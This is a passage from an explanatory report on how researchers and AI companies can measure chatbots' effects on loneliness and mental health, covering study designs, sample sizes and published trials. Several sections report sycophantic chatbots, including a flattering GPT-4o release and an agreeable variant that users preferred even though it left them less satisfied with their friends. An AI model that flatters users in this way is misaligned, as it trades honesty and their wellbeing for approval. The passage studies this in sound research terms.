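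The reasoning setting used in a test also matters, because many models can reason for a short or a long time before they reply, and longer reasoning might produce better answers to a person in distress. In its update on the August versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that covers the vast majority of use. This is good practice, since results from the highest setting would apply to few users.

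### Counting distress in live conversations

A company that hosts its model can also search real conversations for signs of trouble. In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show such signs in a given week. City AM's *ChatGPT* reports more than 800 million weekly users, so even a tiny share is many people.

| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
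|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress.

Estimates of rare events are sensitive to mistakes by the software that detects them. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are emotionally attached to the chatbot, and a detector correctly flags 90 per cent of them, or 1,350 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else, that adds about 4,990 people. About one in five flagged users would then be attached, and a company that counted flags would report a share of 0.63 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent.

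If the company knows how often the detector errs, it can correct the estimate:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0063 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005), or about 0.15 per cent, which is the correct rate. But if the company believed the false alarm rate was 0.4 per cent instead of 0.5, it would get 0.26 per cent, which is about three-quarters too high. OpenAI warns that its own figures may change materially as its methods improve, so a change from one year to the next could be due only to a new detector.

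Comparing two models in an A/B test avoids some of this trouble, because the detector makes similar mistakes with both. But there are few cases to compare. Suppose one attached user in ten receives a bad reply in a given week, which is 15 people in every 100,000 users. If 100,000 people try each model, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10 or 11 cases, so the new model would have to be about 70 per cent worse before anyone could be reasonably sure it was worse. With ten million users on each model, a difference of about 7 per cent would be enough. Small A/B tests before a release will therefore miss most such changes, while a staged rollout to millions of people could detect them.

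A developer could learn more from the same data by counting users who show attachment as well as bad replies. Suppose it randomly assigns a million users to each model, and 0.17 per cent of the new model's users show attachment, compared with 0.15 per cent of the old model's. That difference, 1,700 people instead of 1,500, is larger than chance would normally produce, so the new model has probably changed how people behave. This count is closer to evidence about people's lives than any score for replies, but it still depends on what users type, and someone who stops seeing friends may never mention it.

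### Does a better score mean that people are better off?

A test score can justify a release decision on grounds of wellbeing only if models that score higher also treat real users better, and users are better off as a result.

The evidence is mixed on whether tests predict how a model treats users in live conversations. OpenAI's October 2025 update improved both test scores and live replies, but GPT-5.1 Thinking's test score and live results moved in opposite directions. Failure rates can also be far higher on tests than in ordinary use. Researchers who audited 20,000 real conversations with an AI system for mental health support found no case of a user at risk of suicide not receiving crisis resources, although the system had failed much more often on test sets. This is reassuring about the system, but it also means the tests were a poor guide to how often it failed in real use.

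There is very little evidence on the second point. None of the tests described here tracked whether users became less lonely or saw more of their friends. Clinicians' judgement is a reasonable substitute for such evidence in an emergency, where nobody needs a trial to know that a chatbot should not encourage suicide. It is much less reliable for predicting whether a friendly late-night reply makes someone more or less likely to go out the next evening.

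A measure can mislead even when it seems likely to predict an outcome, as a case from medicine shows. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but a large randomised trial found that patients who took one of two such drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

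Emotional reliance scores may not predict loneliness, because the test covers conversations that suggest heightened attachment, and OpenAI estimates that only about 0.03 per cent of messages do. If chatbots make people lonelier, much of the effect could come from the remaining messages, even if every reply is faultless, as people spend evenings asking about recipes, films and travel plans that they might once have discussed with a friend.

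A company could check whether its scores predict how users fare by recording the scores for each version it releases and asking a random sample of that version's users about loneliness and contact with friends. It would need more than a handful of versions, because a few could easily fall in the right order by chance. If the versions that scored better on emotional reliance repeatedly left users less lonely, the company could trust the score when it had no time for a user study. Without such a record, the score is still useful for catching replies that nobody would defend, but it gives the company little basis for telling the public that a new model is good for them.

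## Designing a study that isolates a model's effect on people

A company has to measure its model's effect on users before it can check whether its test scores predict how those users fare. Comparing how people were doing before and after the release rarely works, and recent figures on office jobs in the United States show why.

### Why a trend is not enough

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. AI is an obvious possible cause, but Irwin and Brown (2026) point out in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers also named higher interest rates and the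 end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

The size of the gap depends on which trend one extends. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* found that a group of white-collar sectors had about 3 million fewer jobs than if employment had kept growing at its 2015 to 2019 rate of 1.9 per cent a year. Levanon is the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, so even colleagues can reach estimates that differ by a factor of two.

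The timing can also mislead. Employment in the core white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), and OpenAI launched ChatGPT on the last day of that month. The launch came too late to affect hiring that month, although on a chart the two dates would look like strong evidence that it had. The statistics blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) criticises social media research for relying on charts of this kind, in which a vertical line marks the arrival of a technology.

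A comparison helps to identify the cause of a change. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job postings that were entry-level was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This difference makes AI a more likely cause of the drop. But those industries may also have hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, which could also explain it. Even if AI did reduce hiring, nobody could tell from these figures which model was responsible, and someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know that.

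### Four designs and the questions they answer

To isolate a model's effect, researchers need two groups of people who are alike except for the model they use.

| Design | Question it answers | AI as such, or one version? |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to the old or new model | Is the new version better or worse for its users than the old one? | One version |
| Paid deactivation | How do users fare when they give up AI for a while? | AI as such |
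| Random encouragement | What does the product do to people who use it only because someone encouraged them? | Either |
| Staged rollout by region or school | What happens to a whole community when the product arrives? | Either, but usually a new kind of product |

The example of the warmer chatbot and its 2,000 volunteers uses random assignment. Both groups live through the same recession and the same school holidays, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the chatbot. This design fits most release decisions best, but it doesn't show whether either version is good for people. If both make their users equally lonely, the company will find no difference.

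Researchers can address that broader question by paying people to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services so that participants could not switch to Claude, for example. It also checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Nearly one in five of those who finished the two weeks broke the rule at least once. Researchers should keep such people in their assigned group, because people who manage to stay away from AI probably differ from people who don't.

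The method misses the users who are most attached to the product. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, whereas about 12 per cent of respondents in the consumer surplus survey refused $500 a month to do so. The $80 bonus for staying away for two weeks may also affect how participants feel. Giving up a tool is also different from never having had it. An employee who has forgotten how to draft a report will have a bad fortnight without AI, but she might have been fine if she had never started using it.

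Sometimes a company cannot withhold a product, for instance because it has published the model's weights. It can still choose people at random and encourage them to use it, perhaps with a free online lesson. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who are offered the lesson use the model, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, and that they end up 0.02 SD lonelier on average. The offer changed the behaviour of only one person in five, so the effect on those people is

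difference in loneliness / difference in use = 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 SD

This is correct only if the lesson affects loneliness solely by getting people to use the model. If people took the lesson together in a library, they might become less lonely by making friends there. The result also applies only to people who needed encouragement to use the model, and keen users might be affected quite differently.

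In a staged rollout, the product reaches some regions or schools before others. Researchers compare everyone in the places that have it, including people who never use it, with everyone in the places that don't have it yet. Ideally the company randomises the order. The best-known example of this design was not randomised, but it shows that researchers can learn a lot from a staged release, although precise estimates are hard to get.

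### How Facebook spread across colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it opened to one college after another and required users to have an email address from one of those colleges. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this rollout to estimate Facebook's effect on students.

The researchers collected the dates on which Facebook arrived at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page. They matched these dates with a national health survey with more than 430,000 student responses from 2000 to 2008. One question was how often students had felt so depressed that it was hard to function. The researchers combined the answers to the mental health questions into one index.

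Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose the share of students with depression rises from 24 to 28 per cent at a college that has just received Facebook, and from 22 to 24 per cent at a college that is still waiting. The estimated effect is

(28 − 24) − (24 − 22) = 2 percentage points

The change at the waiting college stands in for what would have happened at the other one without Facebook. To apply this to many colleges and surveys at once, the researchers used a regression of the form

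Y = α + δ + β × F + controls + error

Y is a student's score on the index. Each college has its own α, which removes permanent differences between colleges. Each survey round has its own δ, which removes anything that affected all students at the time, such as a weak job market. F is 1 if the college had Facebook and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of Facebook's arrival.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook worsened the index by 0.085 SD. They calculated that this is equivalent to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25 per cent.

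The main reason to doubt the estimate is the order of the rollout. More selective colleges received Facebook earlier, and their students already had worse mental health. A permanent difference does not bias the estimate, but a faster decline in mental health at those colleges would. In the semesters before Facebook arrived, however, mental health at the early and late colleges had moved in parallel. When the researchers allowed each group of colleges its own trend, the effect fell only slightly, to 0.077 SD. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they had enrolled in different years.

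Braghieri and colleagues faced another problem common to all staged rollouts. Once most colleges had Facebook, a standard regression partly compared colleges that had just received it with colleges that had received it earlier. If the harm grows over time, the earlier colleges are still getting worse, so this comparison understates the harm at the newer ones. Newer methods leave out such comparisons, and with them the researchers found that the effect grew with time. But they could follow it for only two semesters after the semester of arrival, because after that there were no colleges without Facebook left to compare against. A company that wants to learn about slow effects therefore has to keep its last group waiting long enough for those effects to appear.

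The imprecision of this estimate is a reason to doubt that a developer could usefully copy the design for a chatbot. The standard error, a measure of how far chance may have moved the result, was 0.033 SD, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.02 and 0.15 SD. A simple randomised trial with the same 360,000 or so responses would have had a standard error of about 0.003. Students at one college share the same winter, exams and counselling service, so another thousand students there add much less information than a thousand unrelated people would.

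The usual correction for this divides the number of people by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of people in each place and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between places. In a trial with 100 schools of 500 students each and an ICC of just 0.02, the divisor is about 11, so 50,000 students are worth only about 4,600. Adding schools would help far more than adding students to each school.

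With a standard error of 0.033, researchers can reliably detect effects of about 0.09 SD or more. That precision was just enough to study the arrival of Facebook, when it had few close substitutes. The difference in effect between two versions of a chatbot is probably much smaller, and people in regions still waiting for the new version could use a rival chatbot. A staged rollout by place is better suited to a new kind of product, such as an AI tutor for schools that have none.

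### How many people a study needs

For a trial that randomly assigns individuals, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect in SDs. The 1.96 comes from using a 5 per cent test, which means accepting a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

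A survey before the study begins can reduce the number of people a trial needs. Most people who are lonely in week eight were already lonely in week zero, so researchers can remove the part of each person's final score that the first survey predicts. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs only 1 − ρ² times as many people as it would without the first survey. With a correlation of 0.8, it needs 36 per cent as many.

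| Effect to detect | People in each group, no baseline survey | Baseline correlated 0.8 | Baseline correlated 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 | 576 | 770 |
| 0.02 SD | 40,000 | 14,400 | 19,300 |
| 0.01 SD | 160,000 | 57,600 | 77,100 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for a short questionnaire. The three-question loneliness scale has a reliability of about 0.72, so even if nobody's loneliness changed, two rounds of answers would be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.72. A company can get closer to 0.8 by asking the questions several times before and several times after, and averaging each set of answers.

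For a study comparing one version of a chatbot with the next, planning for an effect of 0.01 or 0.02 SD seems more realistic than planning for 0.1, unless the new version has a very different personality. Leaving Facebook for four weeks improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD, and two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by about 0.10 SD in Zhao and colleagues' trial. Switching between chatbot versions is a much smaller change than either of these.

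With 2,000 volunteers, the company could reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 SD or more, even with a good baseline survey. Harm from the new version would have to be almost as large as the benefit of two weeks without AI for the study to detect it reliably. The study would most likely find "no significant difference", and the company might then announce that the chatbot was safe, although the study had little chance of finding a problem.

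Effects this small can still matter. Suppose 20 per cent of users count as lonely and loneliness roughly follows a bell curve. An increase in average loneliness of 0.01 SD would raise the share to about 20.3 per cent, or about 280,000 more lonely people among 100 million users.

University researchers could rarely afford a trial with 320,000 people, but a company with 800 million weekly users could run one. If only one user in 20 answered a short survey, the company would have to invite 6.4 million people, less than 1 per cent of its users. The people who answer would not be typical of all users, but the company can still compare the versions fairly among them as long as the version people use does not affect whether they answer.

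An encouragement design needs a much larger sample. In the example of the free lesson, the effect on people who took up the model was 0.1 SD, but the researchers would have to detect a difference of only 0.02 SD between the groups. They would therefore need 40,000 people in each group instead of 1,600.

### What goes wrong, and how it shows

Dropout can bias the comparison between groups. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in each group are lonely, so the new chatbot has had no effect. If 50 of the lonely people with the new chatbot stop answering surveys, 150 of the remaining 950 are lonely, or 15.8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. The new chatbot then appears to have reduced loneliness by about 4 percentage points.

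A difference in dropout rates between the two groups is a warning sign. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 14 per cent of those who gave up AI for two weeks did not complete the final survey, compared with 26 per cent of the control group. The likely reason is that the control group could earn a bonus of only $5.71. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but such adjustments rely on what they know about the people who left. A blunter check is to assume the worst about everyone who is missing. If all 50 missing people in the example were lonely, the apparent benefit would disappear.

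Companies face a version of this problem even without volunteers. If a company surveys only people who still use its chatbot, it leaves out anyone who disliked the new version enough to quit and anyone whose life improved so much that they no longer wanted it. The company should survey everyone it assigned to each version, including those who have left.

Participants who are paid to give up AI and then asked about loneliness can easily guess what the researchers expect. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the control group to give up AI too, but for only one day, so that both groups had a similar experience of joining the study. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because participants still know whether they gave up AI for a day or a fortnight.

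Participants' expectations are less likely to distort a trial of two versions, because the company does not have to tell anyone which one they have. Participants would still recognize a much warmer chatbot, however. At the end, researchers should ask participants what they think the study was about and which version they had, then check whether the effect appears only among those who guessed correctly. They should also include outcomes that expectations are less likely to influence, such as a count of phone calls. Expectations are less of a concern in the Facebook study, because students were filling in a general health survey that didn't mention social media and so had no reason to think of Facebook as they answered.

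**Novelty.** People may spend hours with a new voice feature in the first week and forget about it by the fourth, so an early harm or benefit could fade. The company can check for this by estimating the effect for each week separately, and should wait before drawing a conclusion if the effect is shrinking towards zero. Effects can also grow over time, as Facebook's did, so an eight-week study could miss most of a harm.

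**Effects on people who do not use the product.** Suppose the new chatbot increases loneliness among its users by 3 percentage points. They also call their friends less, and those friends, who are in the control group with the old chatbot, become lonelier by 2 points. A trial that compares the two groups would show a difference of only 1 point, although both became lonelier. Friends can also benefit, for example if good advice from a chatbot helps its users become better friends.

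A trial that randomises only individuals cannot show whether a product affects people who do not have it. To measure that, researchers need to vary how common the product is. They could give the new version to 20 per cent of students at some schools and 80 per cent at others, then compare the students who did not get it. If those at the 80 per cent schools are lonelier, the product is probably affecting them.

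Braghieri and colleagues' estimate combines effects on users and non-users, which they could not separate because the survey did not record who had a Facebook account. About 85 per cent of students at colleges with Facebook had one. If only the other 15 per cent had been harmed, the effect on each of them would have been about 0.57 SD, which is implausibly large. The effect on severe depression (0.07 SD) was also close to the effect on feelings of depression in the 2018 deactivation experiment (0.09 SD). This suggests that most of the harm came from using Facebook, but the researchers advise caution because the two studies differ in many ways.

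Chatbots may affect people other than their users less than social networks do, since a person can use a chatbot without their friends joining. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may do so instead of phoning a parent, and a study that doesn't include the parent won't measure the effect on them.

### Studies that outlast the models they test

A company that begins a study on the day it releases a model might need 84 days to finish it: two weeks to recruit and survey people, eight weeks for them to use the chatbot, and two weeks to collect late replies and analyse the results. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. In October alone, it also updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and added GPT-6.1 Terra, so a participant could easily have used several models by the end of the study.

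The model under test may change during a study. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that some early reviewers complained about GPT-6.2, and that OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements. Researchers should record the exact version each participant used each day, and a company that wants to test one version has to keep it unchanged for participants.

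The staged rollouts that companies already run are of little use for isolating a model's effect on people. The first stage for GPT-6 Astra lasted only days and reached organisations, which differ from ordinary users in almost every way that matters for loneliness. Companies would have to give the model to randomly chosen people first and make others wait for weeks.

The study need not delay the release for everyone. In the earlier example, 20 million people each valued the new model at $2 a month more than the old one, so a two-month delay would cost them $80 million in total. If the company instead released the new model but kept a random 200,000 people on the old one for two months, the cost would be $800,000. Most people would already have the new model when the results arrived, but the company could still restrict or withdraw it.

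A company could also study a family of closely related models, such as GPT-6 and its successors. If it ran the same comparison on four successive releases, with 40,000 people in each group each time, it could detect an average effect of 0.01 SD per release. It would then know whether its way of building chatbots tends to make people lonelier, even if it remained unsure about the effect of any single release.

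A chatbot's personality can change suddenly. A study of GPT-4o in March 2025 would have been a poor guide to the sycophantic version that OpenAI released under the same name in April, so it may be better to study features than models. A company can randomly switch long-term memory or a warmer tone on or off for some users and keep those settings through several updates. Findings about memory are more likely to apply to the next model than findings about a single model such as GPT-6.1 Terra.

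The company could also keep a small random group on an old model for a year. If six releases in a row each made people lonelier by 0.01 SD, and the effects added up, everyone else would end up 0.06 SD lonelier than this group. Detecting that difference would take only about 4,400 people per group, compared with 160,000 per group for the effect of one release, but the company would not learn which release was responsible. Many people would resent a year with an outdated chatbot and move to a rival's, and the company could not ethically keep them on a model with a known safety flaw. Participants would have to agree in advance to stay on the old model, and six months might be more realistic.

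A standing panel would also save time. The company, or a regulator, would recruit perhaps 50,000 users who agree to answer a short survey every month and to receive new models at different times. When a model is ready, the baseline data already exist, and the company can randomly assign half the panel to the new model that day. With a baseline correlation of 0.72, a panel of this size could detect an effect of about 0.018 SD. If that half received the model a month before everyone else, the company would have results on mood, loneliness and social contact before the general release.

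Panels have their own problems. People who answer a survey every month are unusually conscientious, and some will get bored and leave. Someone who used one experimental chatbot in the autumn may still be affected by it during a winter trial of another. Reassigning people to groups for each trial spreads these effects evenly across the groups, and new recruits can replace those who leave.

A month with a panel is still far too short to detect the loss of an established skill. The panel would help mainly through its records. If an accountant takes a supervised writing test when she joins and again every year, researchers can see whether her writing gets worse. To find out whether AI caused the decline, they would also need a group randomly assigned to use less AI, or a different kind, throughout, and few people would agree to that for long.

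## Experimental evidence on loneliness and emotional wellbeing

Published trials of how chatbots affect loneliness are much smaller than the studies a company could run on its own users, and most last two to four weeks. A few surveys have followed users for a year.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a 28-day trial they ran for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. A total of 981 people finished, about 109 in each of the nine groups.

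By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. The chatbot may have been taking the place of friends, but every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

The comparisons between groups are more informative. Among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those with either voice ended up less lonely than those with text, by about 0.05 SD or less. But holding time equal could bias this comparison, because people used ChatGPT for longer with voice (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, against 4.4 with text). Someone who used it for six minutes a day was typical of the engaging voice group but unusually keen for the text group. If keen users tend to be lonelier, voice would look better than it is.

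Participants who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers controlled for their initial loneliness and socialising. But the researchers did not assign people to chat for longer, so longer use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

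*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial recruited 2,539 people, so fewer than four in ten finished. The researchers also used software to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most showed a given cue rarely or never, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations.

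An average can hide an effect on a small group, such as heavy users. If a new chatbot made one user in twenty lonelier by 0.4 SD and did nothing to the rest, average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 SD. A company should therefore analyse heavy users separately, and identify them by how much they used the old chatbot, since the new one may change how long people talk.

### Two weeks without AI

The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence about ordinary AI use because it compares people who kept using AI with people who stopped. Between May and July 2026, 306 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 gave them up for one day. Few used AI for company. About 84 per cent named productivity as their most frequent use, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3 per cent of their conversation topics.

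The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if giving up AI had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD | 0.028 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 SD | 0.019 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 SD | 0.007 |
| Social support | +0.10 SD | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD | 0.053 |
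| Time spent socialising | +0.13 SD | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 SD | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | −0.16 SD | 0.016 |

If 20 per cent of users count as lonely, a fall of 0.10 SD in average loneliness would reduce that share to about 17 per cent. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological wellbeing.

About 8 per cent of the written answers from the two-week group mentioned turning to other people for help or conversation instead of AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Another 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives. If AI makes people lonelier by replacing these everyday exchanges, a test of emotional reliance would not detect it.

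The evidence for the fall in loneliness is not strong. The p-value implies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The researchers had also planned to test mood separately, and a strict correction for running two tests would raise the p-value for loneliness to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, and when a trial is small for the effect it studies, statistically significant results tend to overestimate that effect.

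The findings are also less certain because the study relied on self-reports from paid volunteers and dropout was uneven. The researchers departed from their planned analysis, but an analysis closer to the plan, adjusted for dropout, gave similar estimates.

The result two weeks later is harder to interpret. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. Those who had given up AI for two weeks said they were still using it less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference in use. The participants who gave up AI may have kept up new social habits or come to see themselves as people who had cut down.

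The trial also gives a reason to doubt that long daily use makes people lonely. If it did, the heaviest users should have had the largest decrease in loneliness after stopping, but the decrease did not depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day. The decrease was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around ChatGPT.

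### Warmer and more agreeable chatbots

Most releases change an existing chatbot, so trials that compare different chatbots are closer to the decision a company faces. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest such trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to make five variants ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one variant for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. They also randomised whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

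This is close to the example of a company that plans to make its chatbot warmer and give it a memory. After a month, people with the warm and cold variants had the same average emotional health, on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing (difference 0.00 SD, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The warm group did 0.04 SD better on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). Memory made no detectable difference to either measure.

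These null results are unusually informative. The data are hard to reconcile with the warm variants harming social health by much more than 0.02 SD on average, and the variants probably differed more in warmth than most successive releases do. But participants talked to the model for only five to ten minutes a day, and a few could have been harmed without it showing in the average.

People's feelings about the chatbot changed more than their wellbeing did. Right after a conversation, the warm variants lifted mood by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold ones did, but this effect faded over the month. People rated the warm variants 11 points more engaging in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that ran a one-day A/B test would therefore overestimate how much its users would keep liking the warmer chatbot. Yet people who used the warm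 variants reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future.

People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people assigned to discuss British politics. Kirk and colleagues think this is more likely to be a missed benefit than direct harm, because the emotional group did no worse than 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. However, they did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

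In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a chatbot's agreement rather than its warmth. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o or had no assigned chatbot. One version supported whatever the user thought, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user.

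People who used the agreeable version of the chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt no better or worse overall. The researchers suggest that friends seemed less satisfying by comparison, because people with the agreeable chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives.

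This effect is twice that of giving up AI in Zhao and colleagues' trial, but it needs replication. The researchers had labelled satisfaction an exploratory measure before the study began. They also chose dilemmas in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do the most damage. A second step removed any remaining praise or validation from the neutral version's replies, so that version differed from ordinary GPT-4o.

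In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. Selecting a version by user preference, which OpenAI relied on in its A/B test of GPT-4o in April 2025, would have favoured the one that left people less satisfied with their friends.

### Surveys of people who seek company from chatbots

Surveys can follow people for longer than most trials and can include those who already rely on a chatbot for company. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who increased their social use of chatbots felt more emotionally isolated four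 months later, and people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more.

The first of those results depends on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

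Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, attracts more people who want company. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed Character.AI users. An earlier version, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), covers 1,131 users, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. More intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. But people who used the characters for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. Stanford University (2026) reports that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks, most strongly when companionship was their main reason for using chatbots.

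A one-time survey cannot show whether chatbot companionship lowers wellbeing or unhappy people seek it out. The same group therefore contacted the users again after a year for *Living with AI Companions* (2026). Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 returned. How intensively they had used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later (estimate −0.02 SD, interval −0.13 to 0.09).

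The researchers did find a small indirect link of −0.06 SD, in which people who used chatbots intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and those who kept doing so had lower wellbeing. But they measured continued use and later wellbeing in the same survey, so people may have kept talking to chatbots because their lives had got worse. Almost two-thirds of the original users are also missing from the data, and they may be the ones who recovered or the ones who did worst.

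### Why the results seem to conflict

Other studies have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness about as well as talking to a person. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, loneliness fell slightly faster over a semester among students with an AI wellbeing app than in a control group.

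In a trial at the University of British Columbia, researchers asked 296 new students to either text a fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely, and that the chatbot was no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that texting reduced loneliness by about 9 per cent. With only about 100 students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from the chatbot.

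Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each study compared.

| Trial | Product | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | AI companion | Talking to a person | Similar short-term relief |
| UBC | Supportive chatbot | Journal, or texting a student | No better than the journal, worse than texting |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Wellbeing app | Control group | Slightly faster fall in loneliness |
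| Zhao and colleagues | General AI assistants | Giving them up for two weeks | Lonelier with AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm chatbot | Cold chatbot | No detectable difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with social contact |

A conversation with a chatbot can make someone feel better that evening but also replace a call to a friend. A study that measures loneliness straight after the conversation would record only the relief. Zhao and colleagues found that people saw more of each other when they gave up AI, which is consistent with this kind of substitution. Kirk and colleagues found no harm to social health, but that isn't evidence against substitution, because both of their groups talked to an AI for the same few minutes a day. Any loss of time with friends from those minutes would have been equal in both groups.

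A fellow student may also become a friend, which could explain why texting with one helped over two weeks. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the student trial and the year-long survey, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating for someone who is starving and has nothing else but are a poor replacement for a meal.

If lonely people are more likely to choose chatbots, a harmless product can look harmful in a survey. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion app, than in posts by comparison groups. But the researchers also interviewed 18 people who used AI companions, and many had started during a period of loneliness, grief or heartbreak, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress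 over time*.

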